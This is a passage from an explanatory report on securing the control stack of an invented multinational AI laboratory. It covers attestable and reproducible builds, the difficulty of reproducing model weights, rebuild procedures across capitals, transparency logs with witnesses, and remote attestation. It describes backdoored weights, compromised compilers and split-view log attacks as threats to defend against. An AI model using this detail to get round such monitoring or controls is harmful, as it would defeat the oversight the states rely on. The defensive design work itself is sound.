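This means state F doesn't have to trust a compiler of many megabytes, but it still has to review the source of each intermediate tool, because an attack in any of them could carry forward to the end of the chain. The chain also depends on parts it doesn't build. Guix uses an existing operating-system kernel and a ready-made interpreter to manage the builds, and no one bootstraps the processor. F can reduce these risks by repeating the process on different machines and comparing the final hashes.

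### Attestable builds

All of these methods require someone to repeat the build, which outsiders cannot do when a vendor keeps its source secret. Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds as an alternative or a supplement. The build runs once, inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware provides evidence of what happened.

A protected virtual machine starts from a publicly known image. Inside it, a small observer program records the hash of the source before any build script runs, because a build script can do almost anything and might otherwise falsify the record. The build then runs in a sealed-off area that cannot reach the observer. When it finishes, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement of the starting image and the hashes of the source and the finished program. Anyone who receives the program can check the report without compiling anything.

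The team built a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves and tested it on eleven pieces of software. Five were Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible, and the others included the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. They compared a sandboxed build on an ordinary server with both the same build inside the enclave and a version that used a more heavily protected sandbox. They ran each combination three times and averaged the results.

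The enclave added about 42 seconds of start-up time. Builds took around 14% longer in the default configuration and up to 68% longer with the stronger sandbox. Results varied between programs. The text editor Neovim took 185 seconds to compile on the ordinary server, 167 in the enclave and 312 with the stronger sandbox. The team thinks the enclave was sometimes faster because it works entirely in memory. These delays would be trivial for a laboratory that releases a few versions a year. Even Clang needed no changes to its source or build scripts.

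An attestable build requires F to trust the company that made the protected machine and holds its signing keys, whereas with a reproducible build F relies on its own computer and compiler. In the invented laboratory, that company might be the processor designer in state B. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on protected machines from three different vendors. If all three machines report the same program hash, F needs only one of the vendors to be honest, and does not have to know which. Hugenroth and colleagues also want builders to bootstrap the first starting image from as little code as possible, since every later report depends on that image.

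Attestable builds could be most useful for vendor firmware. If a vendor lets reviewers read its source only in a secure room, the reviewers cannot compile it themselves, so they cannot tell whether the firmware in the servers came from the code they read. A signed report linking the hash of the source to the hash of the firmware would let them check, provided they trust the hardware that signed it. So far this is a research prototype, and its developers have tested it only on open-source software.

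### Why weights have a hash but no rebuild

The model's weights are a file, so a hash can identify them just as it identifies a program. The states can add that hash to the manifest, and a protected machine can check the weights against it before loading the model, which stops anyone from swapping in a different one. State F can rebuild the key-release program and compare the result, but it cannot currently do the same with the weights of a large model.

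One reason model weights are hard to reproduce is that they depend on many ingredients. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists the training code, data, settings, random numbers drawn, software tools and exact hardware. He adds that even publishing everything required for the most open class of release would not guarantee that others got identical weights.

Arithmetic is another obstacle, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000, it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds up to 1001. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the number of chips and sometimes which part of the calculation finishes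 first. Training repeats such sums over a huge number of steps, and the small differences build up.

Cesarano and Monperrus explain that an attacker who breaks into a training cluster can plant a back door in the model, and the resulting file will still have a valid hash. If F retrained the model on clean machines, it would get a different hash whether or not there had been an attack, so the mismatch would not be evidence of one.

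Later work shows that their description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" is too strong. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model using software that fixes the order of every addition on every supported type of hardware. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so the team proposes that many auditors each check some of the steps. Seven states could divide the work in the same way.

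The method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training, according to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method does the sums exactly, so the order of addition no longer matters. In the larger tests, it added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time of each step. It gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the test ran for only 200 steps.

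Large developers already use a weaker form of repeatability, in which training gives identical results from one run to the next. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its V4 training system deterministic from end to end. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for one such system, but it does not guarantee identical results if the number of chips or their manufacturer changes. To use that guarantee, F would need the same kind of cluster as state A, the full training data and enough money to train the model again.

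Spot checks of individual steps are more realistic, if the laboratory plans for them before training starts. The developers would have to fix the order of the data, save the state of the model at regular intervals and send the other members a hash of each saved state. Nobody can create that record afterwards. If state A brings a finished model to the partnership without such a record, the other six can check that they all hold the same weights, but they have to trust A's account of how it trained them.

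## Rebuilding in each capital and handling mismatches

Once the control stack builds reproducibly, each member state can compile it at home and compare hashes with the others. This comparison should expose two dangers named in Reproducible Builds (2017), a malicious person compiling the program and the use of a compromised compiler. Seven rebuilds will expose neither if the states copy each other's hashes or share the same compromised tools. Two states will eventually get different hashes, and they will need rules agreed on beforehand for handling the mismatch.

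No group of states has run a joint rebuild like this, so the procedure here is a design for the invented laboratory. The closest precedent is Britain's attempt to match Huawei's programs to their source code, which took most of a decade.

### The national procedure

1. Each state obtains the source independently. State F uses the snapshot that its own reviewers read, not a fresh copy from the developer.
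2. Each state builds on machines that it bought itself and keeps offline. An ordinary computer from a shop is safer than a server that state B offers as a gift, because nobody could know in advance which computer F would pick.
3. Each state builds every component twice, on two machines. If the two results differ, F has a problem that it can sort out at home before it alarms anyone.
4. Each state submits a sealed commitment to its result.
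5. When all seven commitments are in, the states reveal their hashes together.

A sealed commitment fixes F's answer without showing it. For each component, F writes a short text:

```
state:          F
version:        3
component:      key-release program
result:         (hash of the program F built)
random number:  (a long one, new each time)
```

F hashes this text and gives the other states only the hash. At the reveal, F publishes the text, and anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the hash F gave earlier. F therefore cannot change its answer after seeing the others'.

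The random number prevents a state from guessing another's answer. Without it, state E could take a hash that it suspects is right, fill in the rest of D's text and check whether it produces D's commitment. If it did, E would know D's answer without compiling anything. Including the state's name prevents E from copying D's commitment. Otherwise, E could submit an exact duplicate, wait for D to open the original, and then open its own with the same text.

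Sealing hashes serves no purpose if the correct hash has already been published, because a state could copy it instead of building the program. The states should therefore agree on the source, tools and build instructions first, and add the program hashes to the manifest only after the reveal. The developer also seals its own hash. For a version they have already signed, the states can still test one another by drawing a random phrase, compiling it into the version label of a test copy, and comparing sealed hashes of that copy. Because the phrase is random, nobody can look up the correct hash beforehand.

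Some cheating remains possible. E can telephone D and ask for the result, and two allies might do so to save money. A state could also see the other hashes and then refuse to open its own commitment. The states should set a time limit for opening, perhaps an hour, and treat a refusal as a mismatch.

### Why seven builds can be worth no more than one

Suppose that an intruder has a 0.1 chance of compromising any one state's build machine, and that success in one capital doesn't make success in another more likely. The chance of compromising all seven machines is then 0.1 to the seventh power, or one in ten million.

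Now suppose all seven states download the same compiler, and there is a 0.01 chance that the intruder has tampered with it. If the intruder has, the seven hashes would still match. The chance of an undetected attack is therefore about one in a hundred, 100,000 times higher than before, and adding a hundred more rebuilders that use the same compiler would not reduce it.

All seven states need to use the same compiler, because their hashes would not match otherwise. But each state can check that compiler in its own way, by building it from a readable seed or by testing it against a second compiler with Wheeler's method. Suppose three states run Wheeler's test with three unrelated second compilers, and each of the four compilers has a 0.01 chance of containing the same attack. The attack goes undetected only if the intruder has corrupted all four, which has a one in a hundred million chance.

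These figures assume independence, which the states could easily break by accident. Several states might hire the same contractor, rent machines from the same cloud company or copy the operating system from the same server. In the invented laboratory, all seven might also build on processors designed in state B. After each release, the states could list where they got every machine and tool and look for anything that appears on all seven lists. They should not exchange the lists before the build, because an intruder could use them to choose targets.

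### What to do when two hashes differ

Suppose states D and F get different hashes for the key-release program. They should take the following steps in order.

1. They stop the release. The servers continue to run the previous version.
2. They preserve both outputs, along with the build logs and a copy of each build environment. The natural reaction is to run the build again and hope, but if the new file overwrites the old one, the best evidence is gone.
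3. They compare the two files with a tool such as diffoscope, which unpacks archives and programs layer by layer and displays the differences in readable form. It can show, for example, that the files differ in one date, in a text file, inside an archive, inside another archive.
4. They exchange build environments, meaning the complete set of tools, libraries and settings.
5. They repeat the build, each using the other's environment.
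6. They classify the cause.
7. They publish the finding to all seven members.

The exchange narrows down the cause. F runs D's environment on a spare offline machine, in case the environment contains something malicious. If F now gets D's hash, the cause is in the environment. If F gets its own earlier hash, the environments are equivalent and the cause is a machine or a person in one of the two capitals. If F gets a third hash, the build probably still contains some randomness.

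| Cause | What happened | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source drift | The states compiled different source code | The source hashes differ |
| Tool drift | The states used different versions of a compiler or library | The result changes with the environment |
| Residual randomness | The build picks up something that varies from run to run | One machine gives two different results |
| Operator error | Somebody skipped a step or used a wrong setting | The difference disappears when another person follows the instructions |
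| Tampering | Somebody altered the program, the tools or the machine | The program behaves differently, and no honest difference in source, tools or settings explains it |

A competent attacker will try to make tampering look like one of the other four causes. If a block of the program differs at random in every build, for example, nobody will look closely at a few extra bytes inside it. So even when an explanation is plausible, the states should remove the supposed cause, build again and close the case only if the hashes match.

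Comparing which states' builds match can also help locate the problem. If all seven states' builds match each other but not the developer's, the states should examine the developer's build machine, the kind of machine where the SolarWinds attackers hid their code. If six builds match and one differs, the seventh state most likely made a mistake. But the six may have used a compromised compiler while the seventh used a clean one, so the states cannot determine what happened by majority vote.

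Publishing the cause of a mismatch saves work when the same fault recurs. Volunteers who rebuild free software already do this. Reproducible Builds (2017) lists bugs from one week in November 2017 by cause, including a date, a build path and a random memory address. That week the volunteers also added 73 reviews of packages that did not reproduce, updated 88 and removed 40. A joint laboratory with a similar catalogue could recognise a familiar fault in minutes. The catalogue would also show how often each state reports a mismatch.

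### Most alarms will be false

Suppose the control stack has 40 components, all seven states rebuild each one, and each rebuild has a 0.5% chance of a harmless mismatch. That makes 280 rebuilds per release. The chance that all of them match is 0.995 to the power of 280, or about 25%, so about 75% of releases will have at least one mismatch even if nobody cheats. With four releases a year, the states should expect five or six false alarms annually.

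The 0.5% rate is an assumption, and the real rate could be higher at first. In Levsen's figures, 2.8% of the packages in Debian's next release did not rebuild identically, though the states could fix many such faults before they start. Harmless mismatches also tend to cluster, because a component that picks up the local time zone will cause mismatches in several capitals at once. As a result, fewer releases will have alarms, but each of those will have more.

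A mismatch is thus very weak evidence of cheating. Suppose somebody tampers with one release in 1,000, and rebuilding a tampered release always produces a mismatch. The chance that somebody tampered with a release showing at least one mismatch is then only about one in 750, up from one in 1,000 for any release. A state that accused a partner after every mismatch would nearly always be wrong.

The states still have to investigate every mismatch, because a real attack will look much like a harmless mismatch until somebody opens the files. If they ignored small differences, an attacker would make sure to cause only small ones. The better remedy is to reduce false alarms. For only 5% of releases to produce a false alarm, the states would need to cut the rate of harmless mismatches to about 0.018%, or one in 5,500 rebuilds.

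### When to release anyway

The states need a rule for whether a release can go ahead after a mismatch. This is separate from the rule for how many signatures an update needs before the servers will install it.

Under unanimity, all seven hashes must match for every component. This is the safest rule against tampering, since an intruder has to compromise all seven builders. But with the false-alarm rate above, three releases in four would stop for an investigation, and any one state could block a release.

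Under a rule of k matching builds, a release goes ahead once k states' builds match, while the investigation of any mismatch continues. With k = 5 and the same 0.1 chance of compromising each builder, an intruder has about a one in 5,700 chance of controlling at least five. That is much higher than one in ten million, but still small compared with the risk from a shared compiler. In return, harmless mismatches would almost never stop a release, because three states would have to have a mismatch on the same component. If mismatches are independent, that happens in about one release in 5,800.

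The states should count matches separately for each component. If the rule instead requires the same five states to match on all 40 components, harmless mismatches will stop about 12% of releases, because unrelated faults in three capitals will be enough to stop one.

A third possibility is to give a state that reports a mismatch a deadline of, say, fourteen days to submit a reasoned objection, containing the file it built, its build environment and the difference it objects to. If it submits nothing, the release goes ahead.

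The deadline is useful because a state can use a false mismatch as a veto. Suppose state G wants to delay version 4 of the control stack because of an unrelated trade dispute. Under unanimity, G can stop the release by reporting a made-up hash. It can then plausibly claim that the mismatch was accidental, since accidental mismatches do happen.

If G must hand over the file behind its hash, it can't submit a made-up hash, because nobody knows how to construct a file that matches a hash chosen at random. G could change one date in an honest build and submit that. But it must also hand over the environment that supposedly produced the file, and when the other states run it, they get the ordinary result. G could then set up an environment with a real fault, such as a wrong clock setting. The others would find the fault, correct it and get a match, so G would gain some days of delay but no veto.

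G could repeat the trick with every release, but the record of past mismatches would help the other states notice. If 0.5% of rebuilds produce a harmless mismatch, a state that rebuilds 40 components four times a year should have about one a year. A state with eight has either a badly run build team or a political motive, and in either case the others could reasonably ask to watch its next build.

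A deadline is also risky, because F may be the only state with a clean compiler, and the other six could lose patience and release a program with a back door. The best compromise is probably to require five matching builds for each component, unless a state shows a difference that changes what the program does. That component then waits until somebody explains the difference, however many states agree on the hash. An urgent security repair may not be able to wait that long, so it needs its own rule.

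### How Britain tried to match Huawei's programs to their source

British phone companies used large amounts of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to know what was in it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as Britain's intelligence services, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led on technical matters. From 2014, an oversight board reported on the centre every year. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

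One of the centre's tasks was to show binary equivalence. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board defined this as compiling a product's source code into a program equivalent to, but "not necessarily identical to", the version Huawei released. This is a weaker standard than a reproducible build because it allows explainable differences. The board added that a match would not show the code was secure or well made.

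The centre first tried in 2011 and failed. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code, covering the features that British operators had bought. This was source drift, so rebuilding could not have produced a match.

Five years later, the HCSEC Oversight Board was still optimistic about binary equivalence. Its 2016 report called it a key capability for long-term assurance and "a very challenging requirement", but said early work showed promise. The same year, HCSEC described widespread disorder in Huawei's build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. In December, Huawei promised to supply complete source code and build environments.

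The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2017 report described the partial deliveries and Huawei's failure to get the same result when it built the same product twice. Even so, the board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) page says it concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated.

The HCSEC Oversight Board became more cautious in 2018. Huawei had sent all its source code again, three months ahead of schedule, and every new package contained more code than the old one. Huawei examined four products from different product groups, and the board reported that builds consistently failed to reproduce across them. After significant effort from all sides, one of the four could be built repeatably. The board expected the other three to follow in the first half of 2018 and all remaining products by mid-2020. Until then, it said,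 it could offer "only limited assurance".

That timetable slipped almost at once. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that no British operator could install the one successful product, a piece of broadband equipment, because that version depended on things their networks did not have. Huawei had delivered programs for the other three products, but the centre had not finished checking them. The centre had found out why the builds were so hard to repeat. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some compilers gave different results each time, and components with the same version label differed significantly. The board doubted whether this work was worth continuing, and the centre and the NCSC agreed that it would be better to redesign the build process from scratch.

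Results then improved, and by the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds. Huawei had also committed to binary equivalence for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the HCSEC Oversight Board noted that Huawei was still achieving binary equivalence through a special project rather than through its normal build process, and the NCSC did not expect it to last. The work was also harder because four operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

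The last of these reports, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, again reports eight product builds for 2020 but doesn't specify whether they were the same eight. It covers the period up to December 2020, so it could not show whether Huawei kept its promise for later releases. It found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during the year.

The United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on a trade restriction list in 2019. The centre was part of that subsidiary, so it had trouble getting some of its testing tools and equipment. Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020 to get round this problem. In July 2020, the NCSC had also advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that new US rules would prevent it from giving sufficient assurance about them. A joint laboratory could face the same difficulty if a state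 outside the partnership controls the supply of chips or software tools.

It took about six years from the first attempt to get one repeatable product, and about eight years to get eight product builds. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, and binary equivalence was only part of their work. Throughout that time, the NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects it found and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Poor engineering is also the most likely explanation for most mismatches in a joint laboratory.

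It is hard to know how unusual Huawei was. The NCSC regarded repeatable builds as a normal result of well-managed software engineering, but Huawei pointed out in its reply to the 2019 report that the centre evaluated no other company's products, so there is no comparable record for its competitors. The task was also harder than the laboratory's would be, because the equipment was already in Britain's networks when the checks began to fail, and replacing it would have been slow and expensive. The seven states have not bought anything yet, so they can make a successful rebuild in every capital a condition of purchase and reject any component that fails.

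## Recording every release in a transparency log

Seven matching rebuilds show that version 4 of the control stack came from the agreed source, but not that it is the only version 4. Signatures don't rule out a second version either, because a valid signature shows only that somebody used the key on this file, not what else they signed with it. The developer could show six states a properly signed release while a server in state A receives a different one whose signatures are also valid. This could happen if an intruder stole five signing keys, or if five states signed a second manifest in private. Vendor firmware is an easier target, because a server may accept it on the vendor's signature alone. The chip designer in state B could sign one version for the reviewers and another for a single machine.

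A transparency log is an append-only public record whose readers can detect if an entry has been removed or changed. If the servers refuse every release that is not in the log, and state F sees the same log that the servers check, nobody can install a release without also showing it to F. Browsers, open-source developers and Apple already use such logs, but no joint laboratory does, so the arrangement here is a design for the invented laboratory.

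### A Merkle tree with four entries

Most transparency logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. With four release manifests, it looks like this:

```
              root
            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
      h1     h2  h3     h4
      |      |   |      |
    man.1 man.2 man.3 man.4
```

Here h1 is the hash of manifest 1, and so on. The log joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12. It combines h3 and h4 in the same way to get h34, then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root. If somebody changes one letter of manifest 2, h2, h12 and the root all change. The log signs the root together with the number of entries, producing a short statement called a checkpoint.

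An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. A server that receives manifest 3 computes h3 itself, and the log supplies h4 and h12. The server hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, then hashes h12 with h34 and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. If the two match, manifest 3 is in the log, because nobody knows how to construct a false proof that leads to the same root.

The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. It needs two hashes for four entries, three for eight, and 20 for 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20). Each hash is 32 bytes, so that last proof is 640 bytes, whereas the full list of entry hashes would be about 34 megabytes. A laboratory that logged 40 components four times a year would need about 6,500 years to fill such a log, so it could easily send everyone the whole list, though it would still need the tree's other kind of proof.

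A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing it. Suppose F kept the root of the four-entry log, which has since gained manifests 5 and 6. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to h56. The log sends h56 to F, which computes this hash from its old root and checks that the result matches the new root. If somebody had deleted manifest 2, nobody could find a value for h56 that passed the check. For most other log sizes, the proof takes a few more hashes.

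### Two histories from one log

Both proofs depend on the root, and the log's operator decides which root each party receives. A dishonest operator could keep two trees. The one it uses for F would contain only the honest releases, and the one it uses for a server in state A would also contain the secret release. Each tree only grows, and all the proofs work within it. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, calls this a split-view attack.

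If F and the server compared checkpoints, they would catch the operator, because the operator signed both checkpoints and no consistency proof can connect the two trees. A-SIT lists such comparison, known as gossip, among the defences. Gossip does not suit the laboratory well, because the server is on state A's network and A can stop it from contacting anyone.

Witnesses avoid this difficulty by checking the log before the release reaches the server. A witness is an independent party that countersigns the log's checkpoints. It remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if it receives a valid consistency proof between the two. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to prove that a log is append-only, but detecting a split view takes several. The *tlog cosignature* specification explains that a log's users can check for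 a quorum of countersignatures before they trust an inclusion proof. The countersignatures can travel with the release, so the server can check them without a network connection.

A single countersignature shows only that the witness has not been offered a split view, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs for signatures. The first countersignature is weaker still, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. The seven states should therefore agree on the first checkpoint in person, when they exchange their public keys.

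Suppose all seven states act as witnesses, and nobody trusts a checkpoint with fewer than k countersignatures. An operator with two trees needs k countersignatures for each, or 2k in total. With only seven witnesses, at least 2k − 7 of them must have signed both trees.

| Countersignatures required | States that must sign both trees | Absent states that would stop all releases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
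| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring six countersignatures is safer than requiring five, the number used in the approval rule. With a threshold of five, five states that want to remove F and G can countersign both trees without help. If the servers require six, those five also need F or G to countersign the secret tree, and whichever state does so can read the secret release there. With six, the log also keeps working if one state is absent. Countersigning does not imply approval, so G can countersign a checkpoint that includes a release it voted against.

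This protection fails if G's staff read a different tree from the one that G's witness machine signs. The machine checks only that the log has grown properly and does not examine the releases. Another message on Sigsum's list describes the extreme case, in which a machine and the people monitoring the log trust entirely different witnesses. The log can then show the machine one tree and the monitors another without anyone noticing.

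The states could also recruit outside witnesses, who need to see only hashes and would learn no secrets. transparency.dev describes ArmoredWitness, a network of 15 small devices that trusted custodians keep for this purpose, but counts all 15 as one "reputational unit" because a single team operates the network. For F, 15 such witnesses may therefore count as little more than one.

### One shared log or seven national logs

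Each state could instead run its own log, with the servers set to require inclusion proofs from six of the seven. This gives similar protection, because a release that five states want to hide must still appear in F's log or G's. The states also don't have to choose an operator for a shared log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) allows both arrangements. In its design, several logs can register the same signed statement, and each returns its own receipt containing an inclusion proof.

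Seven logs are harder to monitor, however. F can trust its own log, but it needs witnesses to confirm that the other six show it the same entries as everyone else. If a release is missing from state D's log, F cannot tell at first whether D is slow or hiding something. The seven logs may also record releases in different orders, so the states could disagree about which version was current on a given day.

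A shared log with a full copy in each capital is probably better than separate national logs. It gives the states one agreed order of releases and one place to search, and if the operator stops work, another state can continue from its copy. National logs make more sense if the states cannot agree on an operator.

### The procedure for each release

1. The developer submits the manifest to the log, and each state that approves it submits a signed approval. The log checks the signatures against its written rules and adds the entries. Birkholz and colleagues require a log to record those rules as entries too, and to give auditors enough information to repeat the checks.
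2. The log issues a new checkpoint. Each state's witness machine asks for a consistency proof, checks it and countersigns.
3. The developer attaches the inclusion proofs, the checkpoint and at least six countersignatures to the release.
4. Each server refuses any release that lacks them. The key servers also refuse to send the decryption key to a server whose software does not match a logged manifest.
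5. Each state downloads the new entries every day and searches them for releases that it did not approve.

For step 4, the servers need the public keys of the log and its witnesses. The states should put these keys in the policy file, because anyone who could replace them could set up a private log with seven fake witnesses. Witness keys should also be different from approval keys, so that someone who steals one set does not also have the other.

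In step 5, F compares each entry with its own records. It looks for manifests it never saw, program hashes that differ from its rebuild, and approvals that carry F's signature but that F did not give. Only F can do this last check, because if an intruder uses F's stolen key, the other six states see a valid signature and will assume F meant to approve the release.

A daily search could still come too late, since an intruder might copy the model within an hour of installing a secret release. The states can reduce this risk with a waiting period. For example, before running a release, the servers could require a second checkpoint that the witnesses dated at least three days after the first. The servers would then not rely on a clock that state A might change. Urgent repairs would need an exception. A log entry can contain just a hash, so the states can log a sensitive repair without revealing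 the flaw it fixes.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest deployed system of this kind protects websites. A browser confirms that it has reached the right site by checking a certificate for the site's public key, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Many authorities can sign certificates for any site, so a single compromised or dishonest one can put any site's visitors at risk. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves a valid certificate for Google's sites.

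Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs, which return signed timestamps. Major browsers reject new certificates that lack timestamps from logs they recognise. Anybody can read the logs, so a site's owner can search for certificates that it never requested. The timestamp is only the log operator's promise to add the certificate, so the browser has to trust the operator to keep that promise. The laboratory can avoid relying on such a promise by attaching to each release an inclusion proof, which shows that the release is already in the log.

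Enforcement depends on each browser having a current list of logs. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* (2025) reports that two logs run by DigiCert, a large certificate authority, were missing from Apple's list, so certificates that relied on either would not work on Apple's devices. It also says that Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing Certificate Transparency once they are 70 days out of date. That may be sensible for a browser, since an old list could block honest websites. But if the laboratory's servers followed the same rule, state A could exploit it by keeping a server offline for ten weeks. A server with an outdated list should therefore stop running.

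*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate format with public logging built in, partly because signatures that can withstand quantum computers are so large. Google (2026) plans to use these certificates in Chrome and has no immediate plan to add traditional certificates with quantum-resistant signatures to Chrome's list of trusted authorities.

### Sigstore

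Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, keeps a log called Rekor. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes the current version, which adds entries in batches and returns an inclusion proof after a few seconds. Users should store the proof alongside the software, much as the laboratory's developer would in step 3. Developers can use a tool called rekor-monitor to search the log for signatures that somebody else made in their name.

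When Sigstore launched this version in October 2025, it promised to add witnesses "soon". Sigstore's *Releases* lists "Enable log witnessing" under the next update, in November. That entry shows that the software supports witnesses, but not how many independent witnesses sign the public log.

NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says that the company's AICR project uses the log by default, and that the log is meant to prevent anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it. This works only if the recipient checks for a log entry. Someone who steals an ordinary signing key can still sign a file without logging it, and a program that checks only the signature will accept the file.

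### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the closest deployed precedent for the laboratory because its log covers the software on servers that run AI models. The service handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple publishes measurements (load-time hashes) of all the code on these servers in a transparency log. Before sending a request, a user's device checks the server's signed report of its measurements. If they do not match a release in the log, the device will not encrypt the request to that server.

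Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outside researchers list the releases, verify the log's consistency, download the programs and start a release in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple promised to publish only a subset of the security-critical source code. It also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the programs, so researchers could see the hash of a release for three months before they could examine it. State F should insist on having the source and the programs before a release enters the log.

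Apple originally designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres, and it also writes the software on the user's device that enforces the check. The log makes it harder for Apple to use an unlisted release secretly, but users still have to trust Apple's hardware and devices. In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. This made the arrangement more like the laboratory's, because one company is now responsible for software on machines in another company's buildings, although the two are business partners rather than rival states. Google Cloud (2026) describes a joint platform, built with help from Intel and NVIDIA, that meets Apple's requirements for security and transparency. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core security model is unchanged.

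| System | What the log records | Who enforces it | Who can search it | What an entry does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Website certificates | Browsers | Anyone, especially site owners | Whether the site is honest |
| Sigstore | Signatures on software | Programs that check for a log entry | Anyone, especially developers | Whether the software is safe |
| Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of server software | Users' Apple devices | Outside researchers | What most of the source code says |

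### SCITT, a general standard for logs

The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues comes from the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the architecture became a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. A companion document on how programs communicate with such a log was in the final editing queue in November, and the IETF's steering group was due to consider one of the receipt formats on 17 December 2026. The page also lists 39 related documents, many of them individual proposals about AI agents. One, dated 2 November, covers logging the release of model weights and linking it to attested machines. Anyone can submit such a proposal, so a listing does not mean that the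 IETF supports it.

SCITT would suit the laboratory fairly well. It lets several parties make statements, even conflicting ones, about the same program, so each state could log its approval, its rebuild result or an objection. But each statement has only one signer, so the seven states would register seven approvals, and the servers would have to count them.

Birkholz and colleagues allow a log whose signing key has been stolen to go back to a point before the theft and continue from there. A dishonest operator could claim a theft in order to erase a release. The witnesses would refuse to countersign the shortened log, because it would be inconsistent with what they had already signed. The states should instead keep the old log as evidence and start a new one by agreement.

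### When a log does not help

A log will accept a manifest for a program with a back door if the manifest has the right signatures. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration proves only who made a statement, and that signers can make false ones. The log still makes sabotage riskier, because it keeps evidence of who approved the release that the conspirators cannot quietly withdraw. That may deter a state that cares about its reputation, but not one that plans to copy the model and leave the partnership anyway.

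The states also need to monitor the log. This work is dull and should almost never find anything, so a government could easily let it lapse after a few quiet years. The states could test one another by occasionally logging a harmless dummy release, which no server would accept, and seeing who reports it.

The check for a log entry is itself part of the control stack. If a technician in state A installs a version without that check, the server will run unlogged software and the log will look normal. To detect this, F needs evidence from the server about what software it has loaded.

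## Proving what a machine is running: remote attestation step by step

State F can ask a server in state A which software it has loaded, but a malicious program could reply with the hash of the approved software. Remote attestation addresses this by having the server's hardware sign the report with a key that ordinary software cannot read. No group of states yet uses it to control a shared model, so the procedure here is a design for the invented laboratory.

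### Who plays which part

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, 2023) names the roles in any remote attestation system. Five of them matter most here.

| Role | Task | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence about its own software | Each of the 1,250 servers in state A |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip designer in state B |
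| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that an honest machine should report | The seven states, through the release manifest |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those measurements | A program that each state runs, or one that they share |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | A key server, which releases its key or refuses |

One party can have several roles. The designer in state B vouches for the chip that reports the measurement, and also supplies the expected measurement for firmware that the states cannot build themselves. State A should not run the only verifier, because it would then be checking its own machines.

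RFC 9334 provides a shared vocabulary but does not define a protocol, so a system described in its terms can still be insecure.

Attestation also allows a safer way to hold the decryption key. Until now, each of the laboratory's key servers has held the whole key. With secret sharing, each state could instead keep one key server at home that holds a single share of the key and releases it only to a machine that has passed that state's own check.

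### How a server measures its software

A server starts in stages. Code built into the hardware loads the boot loader, which loads the operating system's kernel, which loads the program that runs the model. At each stage, the software already running hashes the next component before starting it. It then adds this measurement to a register, a small protected store that changes only by one rule:

```
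new value = H(old value, measurement)
```

H is a hash function. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice, and a well-designed machine clears the register only when it restarts.

A simplified version with two-digit numbers shows why this works. Here the new value is the last two digits of (7 × old value + measurement).

| Component | Honest measurement | Register | Measurement with altered kernel | Register |
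|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 00 | – | 00 |
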